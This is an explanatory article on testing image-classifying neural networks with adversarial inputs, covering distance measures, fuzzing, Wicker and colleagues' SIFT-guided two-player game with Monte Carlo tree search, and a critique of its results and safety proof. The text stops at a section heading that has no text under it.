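# Testing deep neural networks with adversarial inputs: game-based search and coverage-guided fuzzing

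## What does it mean to test a neural network with adversarial inputs?

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers in those layers, often millions of them, and nobody writes down the rule that the network ends up following. Testing such a network with adversarial inputs means searching for inputs that make it fail, usually by slightly changing an input that it handles correctly. Machine-learning researchers have built methods for this since about 2013, and software engineers have tested ordinary programs with generated inputs since the 1980s. Two lines of work from 2017 and 2018 connect these traditions. One treats the search for a failure as a game over the features of an image, and the other adapts fuzzing, which mutates inputs at random and keeps the ones that trigger new behaviour.

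### Classifiers and adversarial examples

Most of this work concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function $N$ that takes an input $x$ and gives a confidence $N(x, c)$ for each class $c$. The confidences lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The network's answer, $N(x)$, is the class with the highest confidence. For a greyscale image, $x$ is a list of pixel brightnesses from 0 for black to 1 for white, so a 28-by-28 picture of a handwritten digit is a list of 784 numbers.

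An adversarial example is an input that is close to a correctly classified one but that the network classifies differently. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered photographs so slightly that a viewer could hardly tell, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled all the altered photographs in their illustration "ostrich". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses this definition and illustrates it with two pictures of a panda that look identical to the human eye, only one of which the network classifies as a panda.

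Adversarial examples are much easier to find by deliberate search than by chance. Szegedy and colleagues measured this on a small digit classifier with two hidden layers. When an optimiser chose the changes, a root-mean-square average of 0.058 per pixel was enough to make the classifier get every training image wrong. Random noise of strength 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of strength 0.3, about five times the adversarial change, caused errors on only 5% of images. So anyone testing a network with generated inputs needs a way to steer how they are generated.

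*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) gives a definition that a program can check. Given an original image $x$, a distance measure and a limit $d$, an image $x'$ is an adversarial example if its distance from $x$ is at most $d$ and the network $N$ gives it a different class, so that $N(x') \neq N(x)$. The failure is *targeted* if $N(x')$ is a particular wrong class the tester chose beforehand, and *untargeted* if any wrong class will do. The difference matters for a traffic-light classifier because reading red as green is a worse mistake than reading green as red. Targeted failures are harder to produce. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that a tester can always turn a targeted method into an untargeted one by trying every wrong class and keeping the result closest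 to $x$.

That leaves the measure of distance. The usual choice is the $L_k$ family. If $v = x' - x$ is the list of changes, then

$$\|v\|_k = \Big(\sum_i |v_i|^k\Big)^{1/k}.$$

With $k = 1$ this sums the sizes of the changes, and with $k = 2$ it is ordinary Euclidean distance. $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ are defined separately. $L_0$ counts the values that changed, and $L_\infty$ is the size of the largest single change.

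Suppose two pixels of a grey image change, one by 0.3 and the other by 0.4. Then $L_0 = 2$, $L_1 = 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7$, $L_2 = \sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$ and $L_\infty = 0.4$. Compare a faint change of 0.02 to every pixel of a 28-by-28 image:

| Distance | Two pixels, by 0.3 and 0.4 | All 784 pixels, by 0.02 each |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 2 | 784 |
| $L_1$ | 0.7 | 15.68 |
| $L_2$ | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.4 | 0.02 |

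Under $L_2$ the two changes are about equally large. Under $L_0$ the first is tiny and the second is as large as it can be, while under $L_\infty$ the first is larger. A search that minimises $L_0$ will therefore change a few pixels a lot, and one that minimises $L_\infty$ will change pixels across the whole picture slightly. Wicker and colleagues call the distance from the original to the adversarial example its *severity*, so a smaller severity means a worse failure. They concede that there is no principled way to choose one value of $k$. All of these distances are stand-ins for how different two pictures look to a person, which nobody knows how to measure properly.

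Carlini and Wagner count a changed colour pixel once under $L_0$, whereas Wicker and colleagues count each of its three colour channels, so the same one-pixel change can give a distance of 1 in one paper and 3 in the other.

### The oracle problem

To record a failure, a tester must know that the network's answer is wrong. Software engineers call whatever decides this an *oracle*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. Sometimes the oracle is trivial. If a function should square its input, a tester can multiply the input by itself and compare the results. A tester can recognize a crash as a failure even without a specification.

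Neither helps with an image classifier, because no formula can determine whether an array of pixels shows a cat, and a wrong label doesn't crash anything. People have labelled the images in a test set, but a newly generated image has no label. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, list the cost of labelling among the main obstacles to testing networks.

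Testers get around this by starting from a *seed*, an existing input with a known class, and assuming that a small enough change keeps that class. Barr and colleagues would call this a partial oracle, because it gives a verdict for only some inputs. It is also a simple *metamorphic relation*, a property that relates the outputs for two inputs. In this case, two nearly identical images should get the same label.

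Limiting the distance from the seed does not guarantee that a changed image keeps its original class. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) kept some of its generated digits within an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.4 from the seed, on the grounds that nearly all such images still have an unambiguous class. There may be exceptions, since this limit lets every pixel move two fifths of the way from black to white. A small $L_0$ distance can also allow the class to change. Twenty dark pixels could add the bar that turns a handwritten 1 into a 7, and the testing tool would then log a failure even though the network was right to answer "7". At larger distances, someone has to check the images.

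A misclassified seed can also distort the results. Carlini and Wagner compare the network's new answer with the correct label, while Wicker and colleagues compare it with the network's answer on the seed. The two tests agree when the network classified the seed correctly, so testers usually start from correctly classified inputs. If they didn't, and the classifier was right 80% of the time, one in five images would count as a successful untargeted attack under the first test without being changed at all.

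### Fuzzing and property-based testing

Fuzzing began as a blunt instrument. *Fuzzing Frameworks for Server-side Web Applications* (2024) credits Miller and colleagues with the idea in 1988: generate a huge quantity of input, feed it to a program and watch for crashes or hangs. Modern fuzzers such as AFL and libFuzzer are cleverer about which inputs to try. They keep a *corpus*, a growing pool of inputs, and run a loop that *Fuzzing for CPS Mutation Testing* (2023) lays out in roughly these steps:

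1. Choose a seed from the corpus.
2. Mutate it, for example by flipping some bits or deleting a chunk.
3. Run the program on the result.
4. If the program crashes or trips a built-in check, report the input.
5. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the corpus. Then start again.

Most of the power comes from step 5. Imagine a program that crashes only when its input begins with the four letters FUZZ. Random bytes hit on that about once in 4.3 billion tries. But suppose the program checks one letter at a time. An input that happens to start with F takes a branch that no earlier input took, so the fuzzer keeps it, and from then on it only has to stumble on the U. Each letter costs about 256 random tries at the right position, or roughly a thousand for the whole word. Without that feedback, a fuzzer struggles to get past narrow conditions, a weakness that *Multi-target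 Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) describes for fuzzers that know nothing of a program's internals. (Some fuzzers also build inputs from scratch instead of mutating old ones.)

The loop still depends on crashes for its oracle. A sorting function that returns the wrong list doesn't crash, so a plain fuzzer would miss the bug. Property-based testing provides an oracle for such errors. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced the tool that made the approach popular, for the programming language Haskell. The tester writes a *generator*, which produces random inputs of the right kind, and a *property*, a statement that must hold for every such input. The tool then searches for a counterexample.

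For a sorting function, the generator produces lists of integers. The property requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain exactly the same numbers as the input, including repeats. Both requirements are necessary; for example, a function that always returned an empty list would pass the first. Suppose the function has a bug that drops repeated numbers. The tool might generate the list 14, −3, 8, 0, 8, 19, −7, for which the function returns six numbers instead of seven. This list makes a rather poor bug report because nothing in it points to the cause. Many property-based tools therefore *shrink* the failing case. They delete elements one at a time and keep each deletion only if the property still fails. Here the list shrinks to 8, 8, which makes the cause easy to see.

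How much a passed test tells us depends on how its input was generated. Claessen and Hughes illustrate this with a function that inserts a number into an ordered list. They generated random lists, discarded the unordered ones and ran 100 tests, all of which passed. But only 19 of the 100 lists had more than one element, because long random lists are rarely in order and were nearly always discarded. They fixed the problem by writing a generator that produces ordered lists directly.

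The boundary between fuzzing and property-based testing is partly a matter of taste. Hypothesis, a property-based testing library for Python, has a fuzzer at its core. Hypothesis' *What is Property Based Testing?* describes the computer's part of the work as "just fuzzing" and the human's part as building a test so that fuzzing it exposes faults that fuzzing the bare program would miss. This division also works well for neural networks, which rarely crash and whose interesting faults are almost all wrong answers.

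### Attack, testing and verification

People run these searches for different reasons. An attacker needs only one failure, preferably from a change too small for anyone to notice. A tester wants many different failures, because a developer learns little from more variants of the same mistake. In verification, the goal is to prove that no failure exists within some region, such as all images within a given distance of a seed image.

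An image's *maximum safe radius*, $r$, is the distance from the image to its nearest adversarial example. As Carlini and Wagner explain, attacks give upper bounds on $r$ and proofs give lower bounds. An attack that finds an adversarial example at distance 0.5 shows that $r$ is at most 0.5, and a proof that none exists within 0.2 shows that $r$ is greater than 0.2. A search that fails to find an adversarial example establishes neither kind of bound.

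A failed search for adversarial examples can be badly misleading, because it may have missed examples that exist. This happened with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. The defence cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner designed three stronger attacks, one each for $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, and all three succeeded every time against distilled networks.

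The main reason to test a network rather than prove properties of it is that proofs take so much computation. Wicker and colleagues reported in 2017 that Reluplex, a leading verifier, could handle networks of up to 300 ReLU units (simple units that pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero), far fewer than networks in practical use contain. Odena and Goodfellow add that Reluplex analyses an idealised network with exact arithmetic, whereas real software rounds its numbers. A test runs the real software, so its results include the effects of rounding.

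### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Methods also differ in how much of the network the tester can inspect. The terms for this come from fuzzing. A black-box fuzzer uses no information about the program's internals, a white-box fuzzer analyses its code, and a grey-box fuzzer collects a little information as the program runs, typically which code each input reached. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) classes AFL as grey-box and says that grey-box fuzzers accept imperfect information so they can run faster and try more inputs. It also says that experts don't always agree on how to separate the three classes.

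With *black-box* access, the tester sees only a network's outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal values, such as the activations of one layer, and *white-box* access covers the whole network, including its gradients. A single gradient shows the tester which way to change every pixel to lower the network's confidence in the right class, which is a large advantage. Carlini and Wagner assume white-box access and argue that this is realistic because an attacker who can only query the target network can train a substitute on its outputs, attack the substitute, and use the resulting inputs against the target. Wicker and colleagues object that this still relies on knowledge of a network, but it counts as black-box under the definition above because the attacker does not need to look inside the target.

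### How the game and the fuzzer arose

Nearly all the early methods were white-box, meaning they needed access to the network's internals. Szegedy and colleagues treated the search as an optimisation problem, looking for the smallest change to an image that would make the network give it a chosen wrong label. Faster and more precise gradient methods followed. In 2017, Huang, Kwiatkowska and two colleagues published a verification method that exhaustively explores a region around an image, layer by layer, and also needs access to the internals.

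Later that year, the same two researchers and Wicker dropped that requirement. They argued that a network changes as it continues to learn, so a tester's knowledge of it may be out of date. They instead used the image to guide the search, which they recast as a two-player game in which one player picks a visual feature and the other changes pixels within it.

Software engineers were meanwhile asking how much of a network's behaviour a test set exercises. Guo and colleagues date the earliest coverage-guided testing of networks to 2017. In 2018, Odena and Goodfellow, both at Google Brain, introduced TensorFuzz, which runs the fuzzing loop on a network and uses its internal activations, instead of lines of code, to decide which inputs are new. As far as they knew, nobody had applied coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks before. Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2013 paper that named adversarial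 examples.

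## How is the search for an adversarial image turned into a game?

A tester who sees only a network's answers has no gradient to follow, and trying every small change takes too long. Suppose the tester may turn four pixels of a 28-by-28 digit pure black or pure white. There are about 250 billion ways to do that, and checking a thousand a second would take about eight years. To shorten the search, Wicker and colleagues use the picture itself to decide which pixels to try. They also treat the changes as moves in a game, so that the kind of program that plays Go can learn which moves work.

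### From keypoints to a saliency distribution

The method finds promising pixels with SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, which David Lowe introduced in 1999. SIFT uses no neural network. It makes a series of increasingly blurred copies of the image, then halves the image's size and makes another series. In these copies it looks for *keypoints*, which are pixels lighter or darker than all their neighbours, including those at slightly more and slightly less blur. Heavy blur removes fine detail, so SIFT finds small spots in the sharper copies and large ones, such as the lamp of a traffic light, in the blurrier copies. It finds mostly the same keypoints if the image is enlarged or rotated.

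For each keypoint $i$, Wicker and colleagues keep its position $(x_i, y_i)$, its size $s_i$ and its response strength $r_i$, which is higher when the keypoint persists across many levels of blur. Most pixels aren't keypoints, though, and a search confined to keypoints would ignore them. So the program builds a *saliency distribution*, which gives every pixel $p$ some probability of being tried. Each keypoint becomes a two-dimensional bell curve as wide as the keypoint's size, and the program adds the curves together, weighting each by its share of the total response strength:

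$$G(p)=\sum_i \phi_i\,G_i(p),\qquad \phi_i=\frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}$$

$$G_i(p)=\frac{1}{2\pi s_i^2}\exp\left(-\frac{(p_x-x_i)^2+(p_y-y_i)^2}{2s_i^2}\right)$$

This is a Gaussian mixture. If an image has two keypoints with response strengths 3 and 1, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the program picks a pixel near the stronger one three times out of four. If that keypoint has size 2, a pixel two steps from its centre is 61% as likely to be picked as the centre itself, and a pixel four steps away is 14% as likely. A pixel twenty steps away is only about 2 × 10⁻²² times as likely. The program can pick any pixel in principle, but in practice it will never pick one in plain sky far from any keypoint unless the tester widens the curves.

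The formula printed in the paper multiplies the weighted curves instead of adding them, which must be a slip. Multiplying two equally wide bell curves gives a single curve that peaks halfway between them, so the program would mostly pick pixels between the two keypoints. The procedure in the paper's appendix does sample from the sum. It picks a keypoint according to its weight, then picks a pixel from that keypoint's curve.

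The method relies on a guess about where networks are fragile. Wicker and colleagues argue that when a visual system mistakes one object for another, the structural elements of the picture must have played a part, so those elements are a good place to start making changes. They don't claim that SIFT and a neural network pick up the same features. The search starts from the saliency distribution, and the program adjusts its weights based on which changes affect the network's answers.

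### The players and their moves

Both players are parts of one program. The game starts from the original image. In each turn, player I picks a keypoint, then player II picks one or more pixels and chooses whether to raise or lower them by a fixed amount $\tau$. The program makes the change, and the network classifies the new image. If the game isn't over, player I picks again.

The experiments used a simpler version of the game, in which Player II set one pixel per turn to its brightest or darkest value.

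It may seem odd to split one decision between two players. The reason is that the tester can then vary what player II is trying to do, while player I always tries to reach the closest adversarial example:

- A *cooperative* player II has the same goal as player I, so the pair act as a single searcher.
- An *adversarial* player II picks the pixels and direction that keep the adversarial example as far away as possible.
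- A *random* player II, which the paper calls "nature", draws pixels from the saliency distribution and picks the direction at random.

Running the game once with a cooperative player II and once with an adversarial one gives two distances, which form what the paper calls a *severity interval*. If the cooperative pair needs 3 changes to fool the network and player I needs 12 against an adversarial player II, the interval is [3, 12], and a random player II should give a distance within it. The lower end is the distance to the nearest adversarial example that the search found. The upper end is the distance player I needs when it can rely only on choosing good keypoints, because player II chooses the pixels to hinder it. A narrow interval would suggest that damaging certain features fools the network almost regardless of which pixels change. The wider the interval, the more the exact pixels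 would seem to matter.

The three distances are guaranteed to follow that order only if each search finds the best possible play. In practice, searches stop early, so a random player II could, by luck, find a closer adversarial image than a cooperative one that had too little time.

### What a finished game pays

A game ends when the network gives the wrong class that the tester wants, or when the image has moved further from the original than the limit $d$ allows. In both cases player I receives

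$$R = \frac{1}{\|x'-x\|_k},$$

which is one divided by the severity. A closer adversarial example therefore pays more. With an $L_0$ limit of 10, fooling the network after 4 changes pays 1/4, or 0.25. If the network still gives the right answer after 11 changes, the image has left the allowed region and the game pays 1/11, or about 0.09.

The formula needs no separate penalty for failure because an adversarial example inside the region lies at distance $d$ or less and has a reward of at least $1/d$, while an image outside the region always has a reward below $1/d$. The difference can be small. In this example, success on the last permitted change gives a reward of 0.10, compared with 0.09 for leaving the region.

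The program can compute the reward from the network's label and the distance, without the network's confidences or gradients, so the method could test a system that outputs only a class name. A tester with a different aim could change the reward, for instance to favour inputs that trigger network behaviour no earlier input had triggered.

When moves are random, the value of a position is the average reward of the games that could follow from it, so the move with the highest value may not lead to the best adversarial example. Suppose that four random games after one move all find an adversarial example at 5 changes, for a mean reward of 0.2. Four games after a different move find one example at 2 changes and leave the region three times at 11, for a mean of 0.19. The first move has a slightly higher average, even though the second led to the better example. More searching tends to fix this,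 because the program eventually tries the later moves that led to the example at 2 changes more often.

### Monte Carlo tree search

The game is too large to explore in full. Wicker and colleagues estimate that it has around $1000^{20}$ positions for the small images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs. For the larger photographs in ImageNet, they estimate $50000^{100}$.

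They therefore use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores a small part of the game and uses random play to estimate the rest. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, trace it to two 2006 papers on computer Go. MCTS raised Go programs from average to advanced amateur level, and ten years later it became part of AlphaGo. In its basic form, it needs no expert knowledge beyond the rules of the game.

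The search builds a tree with the original image at its root. Each branch is a move, and each position in the tree stores how often the program has visited it and how much reward it has led to. The program then repeats four steps:

1. **Selection.** Start at the root and follow the most promising moves until the known part of the tree runs out.
2. **Expansion.** Add one or more new positions there.
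3. **Simulation.** Play on at random from a new position until the game ends. Player I picks keypoints in proportion to their response strength, and player II draws pixels from the saliency distribution.
4. **Backpropagation.** Add the reward to the total of every position on the way back to the root, and add one to each visit count.

After a set amount of searching, the program commits to the position below the root with the highest average reward, makes it the new root and continues searching. Player II moves at random in step 3 even when it is cooperative overall, because the simulation only has to estimate a position's value roughly.

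The selection step has to balance two aims. A program that always chose the move with the best average would stick with an early favourite and never discover a better one, and a program that tried every move equally often would waste most of its time on bad ones. MCTS usually handles this by giving each move a score and choosing the highest:

$$\text{score} = \text{mean} + e\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

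Here *mean* is the average reward from the move so far, $n$ is the number of times the program has tried the move, and $N$ is the number of times it has visited the position where the move is available. (This $N$ is a count, not the network $N$.) The constant $e$ sets how much weight exploring gets. The square-root term is a bonus for moves that the program has rarely tried.

Take a position with two moves, visited five times, and let $e = 0.5$. The program has tried move A four times with a mean reward of 0.225, perhaps from two adversarial examples at 4 changes and two at 5. It has tried move B once and found an example at 4 changes, for a mean of 0.25. Then:

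- Move A scores $0.225 + 0.5\sqrt{\ln 5/4} = 0.542$.
- Move B scores $0.25 + 0.5\sqrt{\ln 5/1} = 0.884$.

The program chooses B, mostly because it has played so few games through it. Suppose the next game through B leaves the region at 11 changes. B's mean drops to 0.170, but its score of 0.644 is still higher than A's 0.560, so the program tries B again. If that game fails in the same way, B's score falls to 0.547 while A's rises to 0.574, and the program goes back to A.

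Świechowski and colleagues suggest first trying the constant $e = \sqrt{2}$ if the rewards run from 0 to 1, and the rule that Wicker and colleagues print uses the same value. Under $L_0$ their rewards lie between 0 and 1, but most are near the bottom of that range. On ImageNet photographs, two of their adversarial examples took 113 and 143 changes, giving rewards of 0.0088 and 0.0070. The bonus for a move that the program has tried 20 times in 100 visits is 0.68. Unless the software rescales the rewards, the difference between a good move and a bad one hardly affects the score on images of this size. The search would then spread its tries almost evenly and be guided mainly by the saliency distribution.

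Given unlimited time, MCTS on a finite game would explore the whole tree and find the best strategy. In practice, Wicker and colleagues stop when the best example hasn't improved for a set number of iterations, such as 10 or 20. On MNIST, the search needed fewer than 50 iterations to turn a 2 into a 7 and a 6 into a 5 by changing two pixels in each, and they say they confirmed that no closer example was available. They report no such check for the ImageNet examples, where progress levelled off within 20 iterations. The search may have found the closest example there, or it may have been stuck. They also prove theorems about when a completed search rules out adversarial examples, an idea developed further in a later tool, DeepGame.

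### Results on digits and small photographs

In the 2018 version of their paper, Wicker and colleagues compare the game with two white-box attacks. JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, repeatedly picks the pair of pixels that most increases the network's output for a chosen wrong class while decreasing it for the others. The JSMA-F variant computes this from the network's final confidences, and JSMA-Z from the raw scores before the network turns them into confidences. The $L_0$ attack by Carlini and Wagner finds an adversarial example that may change many pixels, freezes the pixels that contributed least, and repeats until it can no longer find an adversarial example with the pixels that remain.

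The game had about a minute per image and could aim for any wrong class. The figures are average $L_0$ distances, and each figure for the game covers 1,000 randomly chosen images:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| Game | 14.1 | 9 |
| JSMA-F | 17 | 25 |
| JSMA-Z | 20 | 20 |

Taken at face value, the results put the game ahead of optimised JSMA and behind Carlini-Wagner on both datasets. That would be respectable for a method that doesn't use gradients, but the comparison has two serious weaknesses.

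First, Wicker and colleagues ran only their own method and copied the other figures from Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper, which had measured them on different networks. The CIFAR10 networks in the two papers have layers of different sizes. For MNIST, Wicker and colleagues describe a network with two convolutional layers, but their appendix lists the design with four that Carlini and Wagner used. Some networks are easier to fool than others, so differences between the networks may explain part of any gap in the table.

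At least the copied figures describe a similar task. They come from Carlini and Wagner's "best case", which keeps the easiest wrong class for each image and so amounts to an untargeted attack. (Carlini and Wagner's own figure for CIFAR10 is 5.9, so the 5.8 looks like a copying error.)

The other weakness is that the two figures use different units. Carlini and Wagner's 5.8 is in pixels, while the game's 9 is in colour values, three to a pixel. Wicker and colleagues admit this in a footnote and say that 5.8 pixels should be between 5.8 and 17.4 colour values. The game's 9 falls inside that range, so we can't tell from the table which method did better on CIFAR10.

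Counting pixels instead of values might even reverse the order. Each move in the game changes all three values of one pixel, unless one of them is already at its limit, so 9 changed values come to little more than 3 pixels, fewer than Carlini-Wagner's 5.8. MNIST is greyscale, with one value per pixel, so Carlini-Wagner still changes fewer pixels there (8.5 against 14.1), though the doubt about the networks remains.

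Later the same year, a team that included some of the game's developers ran a fairer test. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) compared a new method with five existing ones on the same networks and 1,000 test images. One of the five was SafeCV, the software package for the game. On MNIST, the new method found closer adversarial examples than SafeCV and JSMA, and roughly matched Carlini-Wagner. Carlini-Wagner therefore did better than the game on digits, as it did in the earlier table.

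The timings agree less well. Wicker and colleagues had presented speed as a strength of the game, saying that JSMA takes several minutes per image and Carlini-Wagner ten times as long as JSMA. In the later test on MNIST, the new method ran 18 times faster than JSMA, 100 times faster than Carlini-Wagner and 357 times faster than SafeCV. SafeCV was therefore about 3.6 times slower than Carlini-Wagner and 20 times slower than JSMA. Timings depend on the implementation and the hardware, and the tester decides how long a tree search runs. Still, these results give little support to the claim that the game is faster than the other methods on small images.

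It is also unclear whether the public software can reproduce the original figures. piwheels' *SafeCV* page (2017), part of an index of Python packages, lists releases from October 2017 to January 2018. The guide in a modified copy of *SafeCV* on GitHub describes a single-pass random search and an MCTS search but says that the two-player game for MNIST and CIFAR10 will follow "later". The owner of that copy says that the original code contained many errors and wouldn't run, a claim with no independent confirmation. The guide also mentions a backtracking step that undoes pixel changes after the search. Some of the low severities may therefore come from this step and not from the tree search, and the paper doesn't separate the two.

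### Traffic lights

Wicker and colleagues tested a network that classifies traffic lights, a winning entry in a public competition. Nexar, a dashboard-camera company, had released more than 18,000 images for the competition, each labelled red, green or "null" for no traffic light. The test used 1,000 of them.

Each image has 112 by 112 pixels, or 37,632 colour values. On average, the search changed the network's answer by altering 4.85 of those values, which is fewer than two pixels. It took 0.303 seconds per image, including reading and writing the files. In one case, altering a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence.

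The authors then ran a targeted test in which only "green" counted as a failure. They excluded images the network already classified as green, and the search succeeded on all 500 that remained, with an average of 3.23 changed values and 0.21 seconds per image. They describe this as an exploration of red lights read as green, but the 500 images would also include some that the network had labelled "null", and the paper gives no separate figure for red lights.

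It's surprising that the targeted average is lower than the untargeted one. Aiming for one particular wrong class can't be easier than accepting any, so the difference must come from the choice of images. If both searches were equally thorough, the 500 or so images that started out green must have needed about 6.5 changed values each to bring the overall average up to 4.85. It was apparently much easier to push this network into answering "green" than out of it, and wrongly answering "green" is the more dangerous mistake for a car.

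These figures describe one small network with three convolutional layers. Its accuracy on test images peaked at about 87% when Wicker and colleagues retrained it, so it probably misclassified some of the 1,000 images before the search began. They also point out that a real car would draw on other sensors before it acted. The changes are small only under $L_0$. Each altered pixel goes to its brightest or darkest value, so many of these changes would be close to the largest possible under $L_\infty$.

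### Do the examples survive a change of angle?

In 2017, Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth argued that adversarial examples are no great threat to self-driving cars. A moving car sees an object from changing distances and angles, and in their tests the adversarial effect tended to disappear as the view changed.

Wicker and colleagues set out to refute this. They photographed a few traffic lights in Oxford and used their method to create adversarial versions for YOLO, a network that detects objects in images. They then printed one of these pictures and photographed the print from several angles and distances. YOLO still mistook the lights for ovens, microwaves or television screens and, in one photograph, a pizza. It correctly recognised traffic lights in the unaltered pictures they show for comparison.

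The paper claims that this refutes the earlier claim. Its single example is enough to show that an adversarial image can survive some changes of view, but the paper doesn't establish how often this happens because it reports no count of photographs or failures. The test also used a printed, altered picture of a whole scene, which is very different from altering a real traffic light on a street.

Their explanation is weaker than the result. They credit SIFT, which finds the same keypoints when an image is rotated or enlarged. That explains why SIFT would choose similar places to attack in the new photograph, but not why YOLO would make the same mistake there.

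### What SIFT buys, and what it costs

SIFT gives the tester some idea of where to start searching without accessing the network or making the many queries needed to train a substitute network. Player I chooses among SIFT keypoints, which are far fewer than the pixels, and the same keypoints work for any network that classifies the image.

SIFT works only on images. Wicker and colleagues suggest that a tester could divide other kinds of input into regular blocks, treat the blocks as keypoints and let the search learn which ones matter, but they didn't try it. Small images are also awkward. The guide to *SafeCV* describes a setting that enlarges any image under 50 by 50 pixels so that the program can build a good saliency distribution, and every image in MNIST and CIFAR10 is smaller than that.

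The search is also limited by what SIFT detects. If a network relies on a faint texture or the colour of the background, where SIFT finds no keypoints, the search will find that weakness late or not at all. The tester would then see a high severity and might conclude that the network is robust.

It is unclear whether SIFT helps, because the paper doesn't report running the same tree search without the saliency distribution, drawing pixels evenly from the whole image instead. Wicker and colleagues say that a random starting distribution would slow the search, which is plausible, but they give no figures. They also cite earlier work in which a random search around the image sometimes found adversarial examples efficiently. Changing one pixel was often enough to fool the traffic-light network, so a much cruder search might have done well there too.

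### The missing opponent

Player II was cooperative in all of these experiments, so the game was in effect a one-player search with each move split into two steps. Wicker and colleagues therefore report only the lower end of the severity interval. Their data don't show whether any change to a given feature would make a network misclassify the image, or only a change to particular pixels.

Testing the adversarial version would require changing more than player II's goal. According to the paper, the only change to the algorithm is that when it commits to a move, it chooses the position with the lowest average reward instead of the highest. But the selection step favors moves with high rewards, so the search gathers the least information about the moves an adversarial player II would choose. Programs for games like chess and Go avoid this by having each side select its own best moves throughout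 the search.

The rules also allow a game that never ends, though only an adversarial player II would play it that way. It could keep brightening a pixel on one turn and darkening it on the next. The image would stay within the allowed distance and the network might never change its answer, so the game might go on forever. The paper states that every game can finish, but its rules don't guarantee it. A simple fix would be to let player II change each pixel only once.

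## Can the game show that no adversarial example exists?

The game can show this only under conditions that are hard to meet on real images. Wicker and colleagues' proof that a completed game can rule out adversarial examples within a chosen distance has two errors. The later work on DeepGame repairs most of the argument, and the tool computes a distance within which an image should be safe. For the one handwritten digit where its developers give both figures, that distance was less than 1/200 of the distance to the nearest adversarial example they found.

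### The argument from grid images

Player II changes values in fixed steps of size $\tau$, so the game can reach only some images. Call an image a *grid image* if each of its values differs from the original by a whole number of steps. With $\tau = 0.1$, a pixel that starts at 0.3 can become 0.2 or 0.4 but never 0.35. The argument then goes like this:

1. For every grid image within distance $d$ of the original, some sequence of moves leads to it.
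2. So if the players cooperate and the program explores the whole game, it finds the nearest adversarial grid image, or establishes that there is none within $d$.
3. If $\tau$ is small enough, an adversarial example that lies between grid images always has an adversarial grid image next to it. Checking the grid images is therefore enough.

Steps 1 and 2 are fine. Step 3 depends on *Lipschitz continuity*, which limits how fast the network's confidence can change as the input changes. If two inputs are a distance $\delta$ apart, the network's confidence in a class differs between them by at most $h\delta$, where $h$ is a number called the Lipschitz constant. With $h = 2$, moving an image by 0.01 changes the confidence by at most 0.02. Nearly all common types of layer have such a limit, so $h$ exists for networks built from them, but finding a good value for it is hard.

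The proof also needs a confidence gap $\ell$, the smallest change in confidence that ever accompanies a change of class. Suppose the network puts a grid image $x$ in class $c$ and puts another image $y$ in a different class. Its confidence in $c$ must then differ by at least $\ell$ between the two, and the Lipschitz limit caps that difference:

$$\ell \le |N(y,c) - N(x,c)| \le h\,\|y-x\|_1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|y-x\|_1 \ge \frac{\ell}{h}.$$

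Every grid image therefore sits in the middle of a safe ball of radius $\ell/h$, inside which the class can't change. Wicker and colleagues take it that every image in the region is within $\tau/2$ of a grid image. If so, the safe balls cover the whole region as long as $\tau/2 \le \ell/h$, or

$$\tau \le \frac{2\ell}{h}.$$

With $\ell = 0.1$ and $h = 2$, a step of 0.1 would be enough, so the program would need to try only about ten brightness levels for each pixel.

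### Where the proof goes wrong

The claim about $\tau/2$ is true for an image with one pixel. With two pixels, the grid images form the corners of squares, and the centre of a square differs from each corner by $\tau/2$ in both pixels, so its $L_1$ distance from the corner is $\tau$. With $n$ values, the distance is $n\tau/2$. For a 784-pixel digit and a step of 0.1, the centre of a grid cell is 39.2 from the nearest grid image, while the safe balls have a radius of 0.05.

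The $L_1$ balls of radius $\tau/2$ around the grid images leave most of the space uncovered. They fill half of it when an image has two pixels, a sixth when it has three, and $1/n!$ when it has $n$. With ten pixels, they fill less than one part in three million. Wicker and colleagues say only that the coverage follows from the definitions.

Correcting the distance gives $\tau \le 2\ell/(nh)$, which is about 0.00013 in the example. An ordinary greyscale image file stores 256 levels, about 0.004 apart, so this grid would be about 30 times finer than such a file can record. The paper also allows measuring the balls in $L_\infty$, where the centre of a cell is $\tau/2$ from its corners. But then $h$ must be a limit per unit of $L_\infty$ distance, which can be up to $n$ times larger because every pixel can change within a small $L_\infty$ distance.

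The confidence gap $\ell$ is a worse problem. Wicker and colleagues define it as a minimum over all pairs of inputs in different classes, including inputs right next to a class boundary. Suppose a network classifies a picture as a cat with confidence 0.5001, against 0.4999 for a dog. An almost invisible change reverses these values, which changes the class but moves the confidence in "cat" by only 0.0002. Pictures even closer to the boundary give even smaller differences, so $\ell$ is zero for any Lipschitz network that predicts more than one class. The condition on $\tau$ then requires a step of size zero.

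They suggest estimating $\ell$ from the training and test images. The estimate would be positive but would describe only those images, and the proof needs a gap that holds everywhere.

### DeepGame's version of the proof

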